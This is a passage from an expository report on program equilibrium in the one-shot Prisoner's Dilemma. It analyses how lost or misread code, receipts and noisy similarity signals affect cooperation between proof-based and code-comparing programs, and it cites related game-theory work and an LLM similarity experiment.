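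Peano Arithmetic can express claims about probability. Oesterheld treats a program that makes random choices as an ordinary program that also receives a string of random bits, so a claim about probability becomes a claim about how many strings have some property. The same method works for an unreliable network. Suppose the network loses Bill's file whenever the first ten bits are all 0, which happens once in 1,024 games. A proof that Rose's program will cooperate now has to cover all 1,024 possible values of those bits. For one of them, her program has no code to read and defects. The claim that her program will cooperate is therefore false, and sound axioms cannot prove it. So the improved FairBot defects, even in the 1,023 games in which its code arrives.

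If Rose has made the same improvement, both programs defect in every game. Even a loss rate of one in a billion leaves one case that the proof cannot cover, so the programs can cooperate only if the loss rate is exactly 0. The Löb argument now fails at its first line, because a proof that Bill's program cooperates guarantees that Rose's will too only if her program receives the code.

These programs are like the generals, who never attack because they insist on certainty. Bill has to choose between a FairBot that ignores the risk and occasionally does worse as a result, and one that takes the risk into account and never cooperates. Programs can avoid this choice by requiring less than certainty. Critch and colleagues describe a variant of DupocBot that only has to prove that the other program cooperates with at least a given probability. Other programs weigh probabilities directly instead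 of using proofs.

### What the designers have to believe

To decide what to submit, Bill and Rose still need beliefs about each other. Bill needs Rose's exact text if he expects her to submit CliqueBot, but if he expects some member of the FairBot family, he does not need to know which one. With robust programs, the players thus have to settle in advance only on a broad type of program, not a particular text. It also remains an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect, although a player who switches to FairBot loses nothing if reading is reliable.

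Critch and colleagues argue that players need such beliefs outside program games too. In any one-shot game, playing a Nash equilibrium makes sense only if each player has some reason to expect the other to play their part, and players usually have to communicate to form that expectation. Critch and colleagues suggest that players who can come to understand each other this well could use the same channel to reveal binding programs and do better than mutual defection.

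They also adapt the Löb argument to human institutions. Two companies each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. The companies inspect each other's policies, culture and personnel, and attach the records to a signed statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement contains no penalty for breaking it. Most of the work, they write, lies in adopting the policies and in providing inspection records "adequate to create common knowledge of that fact".

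So people acting in place of programs need common knowledge, although two FairBots did not. One reason may be that the people who read the records also decide what the company does next, so choosing an action is no longer separate from carrying it out. A manager who has read the other company's file can then still hesitate because she does not know whether anyone there has read hers.

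## When does doubt about whether code is visible undo cooperation?

Bill and Rose are in the same position as the hesitating manager when their agents exchange code over a network that loses files. Whether the doubt ends their cooperation depends on the payoffs and on whether each side can still change its plan after learning how the exchange went.

No published model seems to combine lost messages with readable programs. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) leave imprecise code-reading to future work. Duclaux and colleagues come closest, with programs that have only a rough idea of what they face, but their model has no lost messages. The three cases here were therefore constructed for this report by putting Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs on Rubinstein's unreliable network.

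### How sure does a program have to be?

Suppose Bill and Rose have both submitted CliqueBot, and Bill's copy has read Rose's program and found a perfect match. Bill's copy cannot see whether Rose's copy has read Bill's program. Rose's copy cooperates if it has and defects if it has not.

Let q be the probability that Rose's program has read Bill's. If Bill cooperates, he gets R with probability q and S with probability 1 − q.

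To defect at this point, Bill would need a different program. If Rose's program read it, it would find the wrong text and defect. If Rose's program read nothing, it would defect anyway. Bill would get P in both cases, and never T. So cooperating is at least as good when qR + (1 − q)S ≥ P, which means that q must be at least

p* = (P − S) / (R − S).

With the usual payoffs (R = 2, P = 0, S = −1), the required confidence p* is 1/3. If a program that cooperates alone loses 3 instead of 1, p* rises to 3/5. This matches the filmgoers' 60%, since they also stood to gain 2 or lose 3. T does not appear in the formula for p* because a defecting program never earns it.

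The calculation assumes that programs defect when they have read nothing. If they cooperated, Bill could submit a program that always defects, hold back the file, and get a payoff of 3. Oesterheld makes a similar choice in defining the program game, where a program that never stops can count as a defector.

### Case 1: each file may get lost, and nobody sends receipts

Suppose the two files travel separately and the network loses each with probability ε, independently of the other. When Bill's program reads Rose's, it learns nothing about what happened to Bill's own file, so q is 1 − ε. Cooperation survives if 1 − ε is at least p*, or equivalently if

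ε ≤ (R − P) / (R − S).

The limit is 2/3 when S = −1 and 2/5 when S = −3, so when S = −1 it is still worth cooperating on a network that loses almost two files in three. On a network that loses one file in a hundred, two CliqueBots average 1.98 each when S = −1 and 1.96 each when S = −3, compared with 0 for mutual defection.

The calculation uses only Bill's 99% confidence that Rose's program has read his. He is also 99% sure that her program would give the same probability to his program having read hers, and so on, so the successful exchange is common 0.99-belief. These deeper levels of belief don't affect the result because Rose's program cooperates once it has read a matching text, without waiting to find out what Bill's program has read. Bill therefore has to estimate only how often files get through, whereas the students in the Maine game had to guess what the others would guess.

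Cooperation can survive even if the losses aren't independent. In the worst case, the network never loses both files in the same game, so every loss leaves one program cooperating alone. At ε = 0.01, both files then arrive in 98% of games and Rose's arrives in 99%, so once Bill's program has read hers, it can still be 98.99% sure that his arrived too. The limits on ε fall to 2/5 and 2/7, but with a fairly reliable network, cooperation survives whatever the pattern of losses. If the losses tend to coincide, Bill's program can be more than 99% sure.

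So doubt about delivery does little harm to cooperation by itself. Bill's program chooses with only the information that Rose's file arrived, which is no reason to think his own got lost.

### Case 2: each side chooses after seeing its receipts

Now suppose that code inspection may not be running. If it is, Rose's computer sends her code to Bill's. When it arrives, his computer automatically sends his code back. Rose's computer then confirms that it has his code, Bill's confirms the confirmation, and so on, until the network loses a message. Each message is lost with probability ε. As in the electronic mail game, each player's count is the number of messages their own computer has sent.

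Bill and Rose also keep control of their agents. Each decides what the agent will do only after seeing the count on the screen.

This freedom creates a problem even on a network that never loses messages. If Bill can change his agent's action after Rose has read its code, he will show her a cooperative program and then defect, since T is greater than R. To isolate the effect of doubt, suppose an auditor checks the logs afterwards. Anyone who read a matching program and defected anyway has to give up whatever they gained above P, while a player who had read nothing may defect without penalty. Defecting after reading a matching program therefore earns exactly P, and the required confidence is again p*.

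The reasoning starts with the players who have read nothing.

1. If Bill's count is 0, he has no code from Rose. Nobody will penalise him for defecting, and defecting is better whatever she does, as in any Prisoner's Dilemma. He defects.
2. If Rose's count is 1, her code went out and nothing came back. She knows that inspection is running, but she has not read anything either, so she defects for the same reason.
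3. If Bill's count is 1, he has read Rose's code and sent his own, and no receipt has come. Either the network lost his code, in which case Rose's count is 1 and she defects, or she has his code and the network lost her receipt.

Bill's probability that she has his code is the familiar

(1 − ε) / (2 − ε),

which is 0.4975 when ε = 0.01 and always less than one half when ε is above 0.

The outcome depends on S. If S = −1, Bill needs to be only 1/3 confident that Rose will cooperate. His expected payoff from cooperating is 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 1 ≈ 0.49, so he cooperates, provided that Rose does so once she has read his code. She does, because his computer sends his code only after receiving hers, so once she has it she is certain that he has read hers and will cooperate. Players with higher counts are equally certain that the other will cooperate. Cooperation survives as long as (1 − ε)/(2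 − ε) is at least 1/3, which holds for any ε up to 1/2.

If S = −3, Bill needs a confidence of at least 3/5 to cooperate, but his is less than one half. His expected payoff from cooperating is at most 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3 ≈ −0.51, so he defects and the induction can continue.

4. If Rose's count is 2, she has read Bill's code and sent a receipt, and has heard nothing since. It is slightly more likely than not that her receipt got lost, which would leave Bill at a count of 1, where he defects. Cooperating is again worth at most −0.51, so she defects.
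5. If Bill's count is 2, he knows that Rose has read his code. But his last message probably did not reach her, and if it did not, her count is 2 and she defects. So he defects as well.

The same step applies to every higher number of receipts, so Bill and Rose defect even after a hundred, although each has the other's true code and knows that the other has theirs. As with the filmgoers, a more reliable network does not help.

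For any payoffs, cooperation survives here only if

ε ≤ 1 − (P − S) / (R − P).

When P − S equals R − P, as it would with S = −2, the right-hand side is 0. If the possible loss, P − S, is any greater, even a perfect network would not meet the condition as stated. But on a perfect network the messages would never stop, so neither player would be left wondering about a missing one, and they could cooperate.

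In one respect, cooperation is more fragile for the programs than for the filmgoers. Rubinstein's induction depended on how likely the good film was to be on television, but here the probability that inspection is off makes no difference. Even if Bill and Rose were certain that inspection was running, a player who had not received their file would defect, and the induction would start from that player.

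Cooperation unravels only if both players face the larger loss, because one player with a low enough p* stops the unravelling for both. Suppose Bill would lose 3 by cooperating alone, but Rose would lose only 1. Bill still defects at a count of 1. At a count of 2, Rose is 49.75% sure that Bill has also reached 2, and she needs only 33.3%, so she cooperates if he does at that count. Once Bill has a count of 2, he knows that Rose has read his code and will cooperate, so he cooperates too.

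Bill and Rose could also switch off the receipts. If the exchange ended with Bill's code, he would be 99% sure that it had arrived, and Rose would be certain that he had read hers. If S = −3, both would cooperate for any ε up to 2/5.

### Case 3: both sides submit whole programs before the receipts

In this variant, the network, the endless receipts and S = −3 stay the same, but Bill and Rose submit complete programs before any message goes out and cannot change them afterwards. There is no auditor. Each program can read its own count and use it in any way its author likes.

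Suppose both players submit this program: "Cooperate if you have read this same program, and ignore the receipts. Otherwise defect." If inspection is running and ε = 0.01, there are three possible outcomes.

- Both codes arrive, with probability 0.9801. Both programs cooperate and each player gets 2.
- Rose's code arrives and Bill's gets lost, with probability 0.0099. His program cooperates and hers defects, so he gets −3 and she gets 3.
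- Rose's code gets lost, with probability 0.01. Bill's computer sends nothing back, both programs defect, and each player gets 0.

Bill averages 0.9801 × 2 − 0.0099 × 3 ≈ 1.93. Rose averages about 1.99.

Bill's program cooperates even when its count is 1, where cooperating is worth −0.51 on average. He might do better by adding the line "If your count is 1, defect." A count of 1 comes up in about 2% of games, so avoiding that loss would gain him about 0.01 per game if nothing else changed.

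But the extra line changes the text of his program. In the 98% of games in which Rose's program receives his code, the code does not match its own, so it defects and Bill gets at most 0. He would give up 1.93 to save 0.01. Any other change has the same effect, so neither player can gain by switching, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

CliqueBot's sensitivity to trivial changes in the text is usually a weakness, but here it means that CliqueBot detects any exception for an awkward count. A proof-based program could do this less rigidly by looking for a proof that the other program cooperates whenever it has read the first program's code, whatever its count. A program with an exception at a count of 1 would fail this test, but two proof-based programs that ignored their receipts would still cooperate by the Löb argument.

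Choosing early would not have been enough on its own. Rubinstein's result would have been the same if the filmgoers had written down complete plans in advance, with an action for every count, and handed them to assistants to carry out. If Rose changed her plan to stay home at a count of 1, Bill's assistant would not know and would carry on as before, so she would gain her 0.01. With programs, Bill is deterred from making such a change because Rose's program can read all of his, including what it would do at counts that may never come up.

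This guarantee also holds when visibility is uncertain. Rose's program fails to read Bill's text in about 2% of games. In those games it defects regardless of what he submitted, so submitting a treacherous program gains him nothing there.

| | Case 1: no receipts | Case 2: choice after receipts | Case 3: programs submitted before receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that enters Bill's choice (ε = 0.01) | 99% | 49.75% | 99% |
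| Cooperation survives if S = −1 (p* = 1/3) | ε up to 2/3 | ε up to 1/2 | ε up to 2/3 |
| Cooperation survives if S = −3 (p* = 3/5) | ε up to 2/5 | only if ε = 0 | ε up to 2/5 |
| Bill's average payoff with S = −3 and ε = 0.01, if inspection is running | 1.96 | 0 | 1.93 |

The limits for case 1 are stricter than necessary if the players submit whole programs there too. Bill gets 3 when his code arrives and Rose's is lost. Counting those games, two CliqueBots average more than 0 at every loss rate below 1, for either value of S. Bill cannot gain this way in case 3, because his code is sent only after Rose's has arrived.

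Submitting programs early makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, and so are two needlessly cautious ones, such as "Cooperate only if this same program has reached you and you have received at least five messages." With these cautious programs, Bill's average payoff is about 1.78, less than when the programs ignore receipts. Under case 2 no such program could work, because the player whose fifth message had only just arrived would want to back out.

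### Programs that see only part of the code

In the model of Duclaux and colleagues, each program instead gets a probability distribution over a library of eight programs, one of which is its actual opponent. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least some caution level. This level works much like p*, except that the program's author sets it directly instead of deriving it from the payoffs.

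They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. The information comes from either how differently two programs behave against the library or how much their code differs. They use the usual payoffs, with S = −1, and list the equilibria for transparency levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

Full cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency rises. With a caution level of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative one exists. With a caution level of 0.5, the change comes at 0.14 for information about behaviour and at 0.07 for information about code. Programs that require certainty cooperate only under full transparency, like the improved FairBots that had to prove nothing would go wrong on the network.

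In simulations where programs that earn more than average become more common, every population ended in full cooperation at or above the critical transparency, and none did below it. These thresholds are specific to one small library of programs. They also depend on a convention about whether programs can find certain proofs within their length limit, which is an open question in logic. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still supports cooperation, but no single threshold separates the two outcomes.

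No program in this model can be in Bill's position with a count of 1. A fixed rule determines what each program learns about the other, and the players choose their programs in advance, so the model is closer to case 3 than to case 2. Duclaux and colleagues also prove a theorem showing how strict the requirements of case 3 are. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program and any information it might receive, the player could substitute one that takes a different action but looks the same to the other side. If both players have undetectable deviations, equilibria in which nobody randomises can produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

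Suppose that Rose's program receives a summary of Bill's that leaves out how it reacts to receipts. Bill could make his program defect at every count from 1 upwards without changing the summary. If Rose could do the same to him, cooperation would be lost even though every summary arrived. Testing has the same gap because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a program known only from its behaviour on test inputs can behave differently on all others. If no test includes a count of 1, testing gives no information about what the program does at that count.

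Economists have obtained more favourable results for players who bind themselves to a complete plan and get imperfect signals of each other's plans. In *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, Block and Levine (2015) give players a chance of understanding an opponent's intentions. They find that even when this information is weak, a wide range of equilibrium payoffs is possible if the game is repeated. In *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, they consider groups in which only some players receive informative signals. A similar result holds when players can send public messages, and the players report their private information truthfully.

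In both papers, players commit in advance to how they will react to whatever they learn, and this commitment separates case 3 from case 2. The messages in the second paper are also public, while Bill and Rose's are private. Their trouble begins when a message arrives and only one of them knows it did.

### Who can still change their mind?

Tennenholtz's program game looks like case 3, but it could become case 2 because, as he notes, the computer that runs the programs need not be the authority that carries out the chosen actions. If Bill's program prints "cooperate" and Bill then has to hand over his cap in person, he can check his receipts on the way and still change his action, even though his program is fixed.

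The two companies with signed statements are in this position, as is anyone who can update an agent after the other side has inspected it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists this among the difficulties for program equilibrium, noting that others may be unable to inspect the code fully, or its owner may modify it after the inspection. The auditor in case 2 deals with such modifications, but cooperation still unravels when S = −3. Without the auditor, cooperation would fail sooner, because an owner who can switch to defection unseen has a reason to do so at any count and any loss rate.

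Smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions automatically on a blockchain, are closer to case 3. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) studies commitments that nobody can alter once made and that can depend on the content of other commitments. It cites smart contracts as a setting where such commitments make sense, because the contracts execute themselves and other agents can know what they contain. Players cannot act after the commitment phase.

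The same work illustrates the difference with a letter ordering destruction in retaliation for an attack. Once an attack has happened, retaliating is pointless, and a government choosing at that moment would not do it. But an order written in advance can still affect an enemy's decision if it is certain to be followed. Bill's cooperation at a count of 1 is a less extreme example. It makes no sense for him at the time, but it is part of a plan that benefits him because his commitment to it is visible to Rose's program.

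Fixing the code in advance does not always stop the induction from undoing cooperation. Bill and Rose might both submit a program with the instruction "Work out how likely the other side is to cooperate, given your count, and cooperate if the probability is at least p*." Nobody can revise this program, and each copy can verify that the other has the same text. But when S = −3, the program works through the induction and defects at every count, just as Bill and Rose would have. An agent that weighs all its evidence at the last moment therefore belongs with case 2, even if its code is sealed. To get the benefit of case 3, its author has to tell it to disregard some of what it learns.

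### Disclosing what you know

In case 2, Bill has read Rose's program but lacks evidence about what she has received. A little such evidence can be enough for cooperation. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) adds signals about the other player's information to Rubinstein's game. In the version with generals, one general might see that a messenger, probably his own, has crossed the first valley. He cannot be sure that the message will arrive, but he now thinks it more likely.

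Suppose Bill's file has to cross his own provider's network and then Rose's, and is equally likely to get lost on either. His screen shows whether it left his provider. If it did and no receipt has come, either Rose's network lost his file, with probability about 0.005, or her receipt got lost, with probability 0.0099. The chance that she has read his code is then about 66%, compared with 49.75% without the information on his screen. With S = −3, his expected payoff from cooperating is about 0.3, so he cooperates. Once Rose has his code, she is certain that his screen showed it leaving, and she cooperates too. The unravelling stops at its first step, even though Bill still has no confirmation from Rose and the chain of receipts is as unreliable as before.

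*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers private information more generally. Each player submits a device that determines the player's action and whether to reveal the player's private information to each of the others. Both can depend on the devices the others have submitted. A player may withhold this information but cannot lie about it.

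They explain why disclosure should be conditional with an example about war. One country offers another a split of disputed territory. The second country may be strong, in which case it would reject a poor offer and fight. It could avoid war by letting inspectors verify its strength, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack. So it keeps them out. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely to be strong, it makes a poor offer, and the two go to war if the second is strong after all. With a conditional device, the second country can admit inspectors only if its opponent's own device commits the opponent to honour the deal.

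Their main theorem is that such devices can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what they could expect, given their private information, if the others tried to punish them. This includes every efficient outcome. Each device discloses its player's information only to players who submit a matching device. A player who submits anything else learns nothing from these devices, and the other players, who still share their information with one another, punish that player.

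Bill's and Rose's counts are private information too, but disclosing them would not solve the problem. This model assumes that disclosures always arrive, whereas a count sent over the network that may have lost Bill's file could also be lost. If Bill had a reliable line, he could have used it to send his code.

Conditional disclosure could help with other kinds of private information. Suppose Rose would lose 3 by cooperating alone, and she does not know whether Bill would lose 1 or 3. One player with the smaller loss is enough to stop the unravelling, so it would help if Bill could prove his loss is small. He can put the proof in the file that contains his code, so it needs no separate message. Whenever Rose has read his code, she then knows he would have cooperated even at a count of 1. Bill would want to make the disclosure conditional because the proof might expose something else about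 his affairs, like the country's weak point, and he would want to show it only to a program that is bound to cooperate.

Di Giovanni and Clifton also describe a program that implements their devices without requiring the other players to use an exact copy of it. It usually checks what the other programs would do and responds in kind, but with a small probability it discloses and cooperates without checking, which keeps the programs from simulating one another forever. As a result, a player may gain slightly by deviating. If that probability is 1% and the highest payoff is 3, the gain is at most about 0.06.

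They acknowledge two obstacles. A player has to show that the code on display actually governs its behaviour, and code may reveal private information as soon as another agent reads it. For the second problem, they suggest a secure box. Each agent places a copy of itself inside, and the copies read each other's code in full but report back only the actions and disclosures that the devices call for. If a copy tries to pass on anything else that the other side has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

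Such a box would also simplify Bill and Rose's position. Inside it, either both copies read or neither does. The only messages that could still be lost are the two reports to the original agents. If nobody confirms those reports, each agent that receives one can be 99% sure that the other has too, as in case 1, which is well above the 60% they need when S = −3. But the original agents act outside the box, and nothing in it compels them to follow their reports, so someone still has to establish that each agent will do what its copy reported. In 2023, Di Giovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that their model assumes.

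## What if the code is visible but may be misread?

A program that receives no code can detect the failure and defect to be safe, but a program that misreads code has no sign that anything went wrong. Suppose Bill and Rose both submit programs that cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Both files arrive, but a program sometimes misjudges the other. In a false alarm, a program takes a cooperator for a defector and defects unnecessarily. In a false pass, it takes a defector for a cooperator, cooperates, and gets S.

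Some programs make only one of these errors. A single corrupted character makes CliqueBot raise a false alarm, but a false pass would require the corruption to turn a defector's file into an exact copy of CliqueBot. FairBot never passes a defector if its axioms are true and it has the right code. It raises a false alarm whenever the other program would cooperate but no proof of this exists, and DupocBot also raises one when the proof is too long. An agent that judges code by forming an impression of it, as a language model might, can make both errors.

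### How much misreading can cooperation survive?

Suppose both errors have probability x, independently for the two programs, and the payoffs are the usual 3, 2, 0 and −1. When two conditional cooperators meet, Bill has four possible outcomes.

- Both programs read correctly, with probability (1 − x)², and he gets 2.
- Only his program raises a false alarm, with probability x(1 − x), and he gets 3.
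- Only Rose's program raises one, also with probability x(1 − x), and he gets −1.
- Both raise one, with probability x², and he gets 0.

His average payoff is 2(1 − x)² + (3 − 1)x(1 − x) = 2(1 − x). If he submits a program that always defects, he averages 3x, because he gets 3 when Rose's program passes it by mistake and 0 otherwise. Switching to defection therefore gains him nothing as long as 2(1 − x) ≥ 3x, or x ≤ 0.4. At an error rate of one in ten, he averages 1.8 if he doesn't switch and 0.3 if he does. If the payoff for cooperating alone is −3 instead of −1, the limit on x falls to about 0.31.

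With a false alarm rate f and a false pass rate g, the condition for cooperation becomes 2(1 − f) ≥ 3g. If false passes never happen, cooperation survives any false alarm rate below 1, although the payoffs fall as f rises. For example, two CliqueBots whose files arrive corrupted one time in ten still average 1.8 each. False passes reward the defector directly, so cooperation fails once g exceeds 2/3, even if there are no false alarms.

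This calculation assumes that Rose's program is equally likely to pass any defector. But Bill writes his own program and can look for the defector she is most likely to misjudge, so g should be the success rate of his best disguise. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's best model misjudged about 12% of the strategies it read, far below the limit of 40%, but presumably nobody had written those strategies to deceive a reader.

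### Gauthier's translucent agents

The philosopher David Gauthier made an early version of this calculation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which argues that being moral can be rational. He compared two dispositions. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with others whom she expects to cooperate, while a "straightforward maximizer" defects whenever that benefits her. Gauthier called people translucent if others can detect their disposition more reliably than by guessing, but not with certainty.

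Let m be the probability that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate, and e the probability that a constrained maximizer fails to recognise a straightforward one and gets exploited. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. In the notation used here, constrained maximization pays better if

m / e > (T − P)/(R − P) + ((1 − r)/r) × (P − S)/(R − P).

With the usual payoffs, the right-hand side is 1.5 when everyone else is a constrained maximizer, 2 when half the population is, and 6 when one person in ten is. So recognition has to be much more accurate where constrained maximizers are rare.

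Gauthier's formula leaves out the case where one constrained maximizer recognises another but is not recognised in return. With independent errors and r = 1, the formula would set the limit on x at about 0.31 instead of 0.4. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the model by allowing for accidental exploitation. These accidents help cooperation slightly under the usual payoffs, because the payoffs of 3 and −1 average to 1 each, while the formula counts such encounters as 0.

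Franssen still rejects Gauthier's conclusion, arguing that it applies only to a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, whereas Gauthier needs it to hold when everyone chooses rationally. Roh (2005), in *Is the Disposition of Constrained Maximization Chosen Rationally?*, also denies that rational agents would necessarily choose constrained maximization.

Program games partly answer Franssen. Once Rose has submitted her program, it is a rule-follower, so Bill can treat it as one. Rose can treat his program the same way. If x is below 0.4, neither gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. This does not explain how the players would reach this equilibrium, since two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

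### Can slight noise destroy a commitment?

In many games a player benefits from moving first, because the other player has to adapt to a fixed choice. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that this advantage disappears if the second player observes the first move with even slight noise. This result looks much worse for cooperation than a limit of 40%.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, explain the argument with a game very similar to Bagwell's example, with payoffs like those of two competing firms. Suppose the leader either expands or holds back, and the follower then either gives way or competes. The leader's payoff is listed first.

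| | Follower gives way | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the two moved at the same time, the leader would hold back, because that gives him a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower would compete, and the leader would get 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's move, she gives way when he expands and competes when he holds back, so he expands and gets 4.80.

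If the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time, there is no equilibrium in which the leader certainly expands. If there were one, the follower would know that he always expands, so if she saw him hold back, she would conclude that she had seen the wrong move and give way. She would therefore give way whatever she saw, and the leader could get 6.40 instead of 4.80 by holding back. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises gives the outcome of the simultaneous game, however small the noise is.

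Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding randomised strategies. With 1% noise, there is an equilibrium in which the leader expands 99% of the time. Because he occasionally holds back, the follower's observations remain informative. When her signal shows that he held back, it is equally likely that the signal is wrong (0.99 × 0.01) and that he really did hold back (0.01 × 0.99). She then gives way about 49% of the time, and she always gives way when the signal shows that he expanded. The leader's average payoff is about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended part of this to larger groups. For almost all payoffs, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation approximately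 survives when the noise is small.

Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on 120 students, with 20 pairs at each of three noise levels. Each student played five rounds against different opponents, drawing numbered chips from an urn to determine whether the signal was right. At 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 in the last. At 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. In Bagwell's equilibrium every leader holds back, so the students moved away from it as they gained experience. They fell somewhat short of the other equilibrium, in which 90% of leaders expand at 10% noise. Without noise, the number fell from 17 to 14, and Huck and Müller suspect the students were bored.

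### Why the argument fails for conditional cooperators

Bagwell's reasoning seems at first to apply to Bill and Rose. If Bill is sure that Rose has submitted a conditional cooperator, he knows that any alarm from his own program is false. Perhaps he should have written a program that ignores alarms, but Rose could safely defect against such a program.

The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma prevent this. Suppose x = 0.1 and Bill's program has raised a false alarm. Rose's program will still cooperate with probability 0.9. If Bill's program defects, he averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and if it cooperates, he averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7. Bill gains 1 by heeding an alarm he knows to be false, so he has no wish to overrule his program's alarms. Bagwell's follower, by contrast, would lose 1.60 by heeding a signal she knows to be false.

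He would like to defect even after a pass, since defecting also earns him 1 when Rose's program is a cooperator. But he would have to submit a program that does this, and Rose's program would recognise it as a defector 90% of the time. The equilibrium doesn't require randomising, and for x below 0.4 each player does strictly worse by switching to constant defection.

Fixing the response in advance is not enough to produce this result. Suppose Bagwell's follower has to write down her plan before the leader moves, and the leader cannot see it. If he is certain to expand, always giving way earns her 2.40, while following the signal earns 0.99 × 2.40 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 2.384. She therefore plans always to give way, and the leader then holds back as before. Bill's position differs because Rose's program reads his plan and reacts to it.

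A related result does affect some programs. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that a small cost of observing the leader's move has the same effect as making it unobservable. The logic is similar, since a player gains nothing by observing a move he can predict. Reading code also has a cost, because searching for proofs takes computing time. Suppose Rose and Bill both submit FairBots, and each incurs a small cost c to analyse the other's program. Bill can instead submit a program that always cooperates without reading anything. Rose's FairBot proves that this program cooperates and so cooperates too, which gives Bill 2 instead of 2 − c. Two FairBots are therefore no longer an equilibrium, however small c is. If Bill switches, Rose does better to defect.

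CliqueBot and PrudentBot avoid this problem by defecting against unconditional cooperators. This seemingly ungenerous policy gives Bill's program a reason to keep reading.

### Reading only a similarity score

So far, each program has classified the other as either a cooperator or a defector. Bill could exploit this by submitting a program that defects only occasionally, hoping that Rose's program still classifies it as a cooperator. To deter this, even a small departure from cooperation has to make her program somewhat more likely to defect.

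*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs whose only information about each other's code is a single number, which measures how different the two programs are, plus random noise. In the main example, each program has a threshold and cooperates if the number it gets is no higher than that threshold. The difference between two programs is the gap between their thresholds, and each program gets this gap plus its own random error, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

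With the usual payoffs, both players setting a threshold of 1 is an equilibrium. Their programs are identical, so the number never exceeds 1 and both always cooperate. Suppose Bill lowers his threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The true difference becomes 0.1. His program cooperates if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 0.9, which happens 80% of the time. Rose's cooperates if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 1, which happens 90% of the time. Bill gains 1 in the 20% of games where he defects but loses 3 in the 10% where Rose defects, so his average payoff falls from 2 to 1.9.

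So pure equilibria can survive noise when programs compare themselves with each other, but the form of the noise matters. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider noise that can take any value and has a single peak, like a bell curve, in a game where cooperating gives the other player exactly twice what the cooperator gives up. Both programs must then use the same threshold, and it can be no higher than the peak. If the curve is symmetric, two identical programs can cooperate at most half the time, because a higher threshold would let too many small deviations through.

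A signal that is always the same supports only the equilibria of the ordinary game, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable yes-or-no signal can support every outcome that gives each player more than the other player could limit them to. They also tried to train neural networks to find cooperative equilibria. Networks that started from random settings generally learned to defect, but those first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

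Language models differ widely in how they respond to such scores. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and sampled ten decisions at each level. Six models went from always defecting to always cooperating as the score rose, and reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten decisions, and never at 90% or 100%.

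Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were pure random noise. Such scores carry no information about the other player, so cooperating because of one amounts to a false pass, and a player who always defects could profit from it. Three of the models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

### Programs that receive a blurred picture

In the model of Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, which is more information than a score but less than the code. A rule called a transparency map determines this distribution. If the map assigns the same distribution to every program, the distribution reveals nothing and the game is the ordinary one. If it always puts 100% on the true program, the result is Tennenholtz's game.

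In their experiment, the distribution puts most weight on the true program and less on other programs the more they differ from it. One version of the map measures the difference between two programs by counting how many of the eight programs in the library they choose different actions against. The other version counts the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger one.

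The published outcomes are enough to work out what Bill's program receives if Rose submits TitForTatBot, the map uses behaviour, and the transparency level is 0.47.

| Candidate | What it does when it can see the other program | Opponents it treats differently from TitForTatBot | Probability | Would DupocBot cooperate with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | does what the other would do against CooperateBot | 0 | 64.3% | yes |
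| DupocBot | cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will | 2 | 11.0% | yes |
| EBot | defects if the other would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the other would cooperate with CooperateBot or a mirror program | 2 | 11.0% | no |
| CooperateBot | always cooperates | 3 | 4.6% | yes |
| DBot | does the opposite of what the other would do against DefectBot | 3 | 4.6% | no |
| OBot | cooperates if the other would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 4 | 1.9% | no |
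| CUPOD | defects if it finds a proof that the other will | 4 | 1.9% | no |
| DefectBot | always defects | 5 | 0.8% | no |

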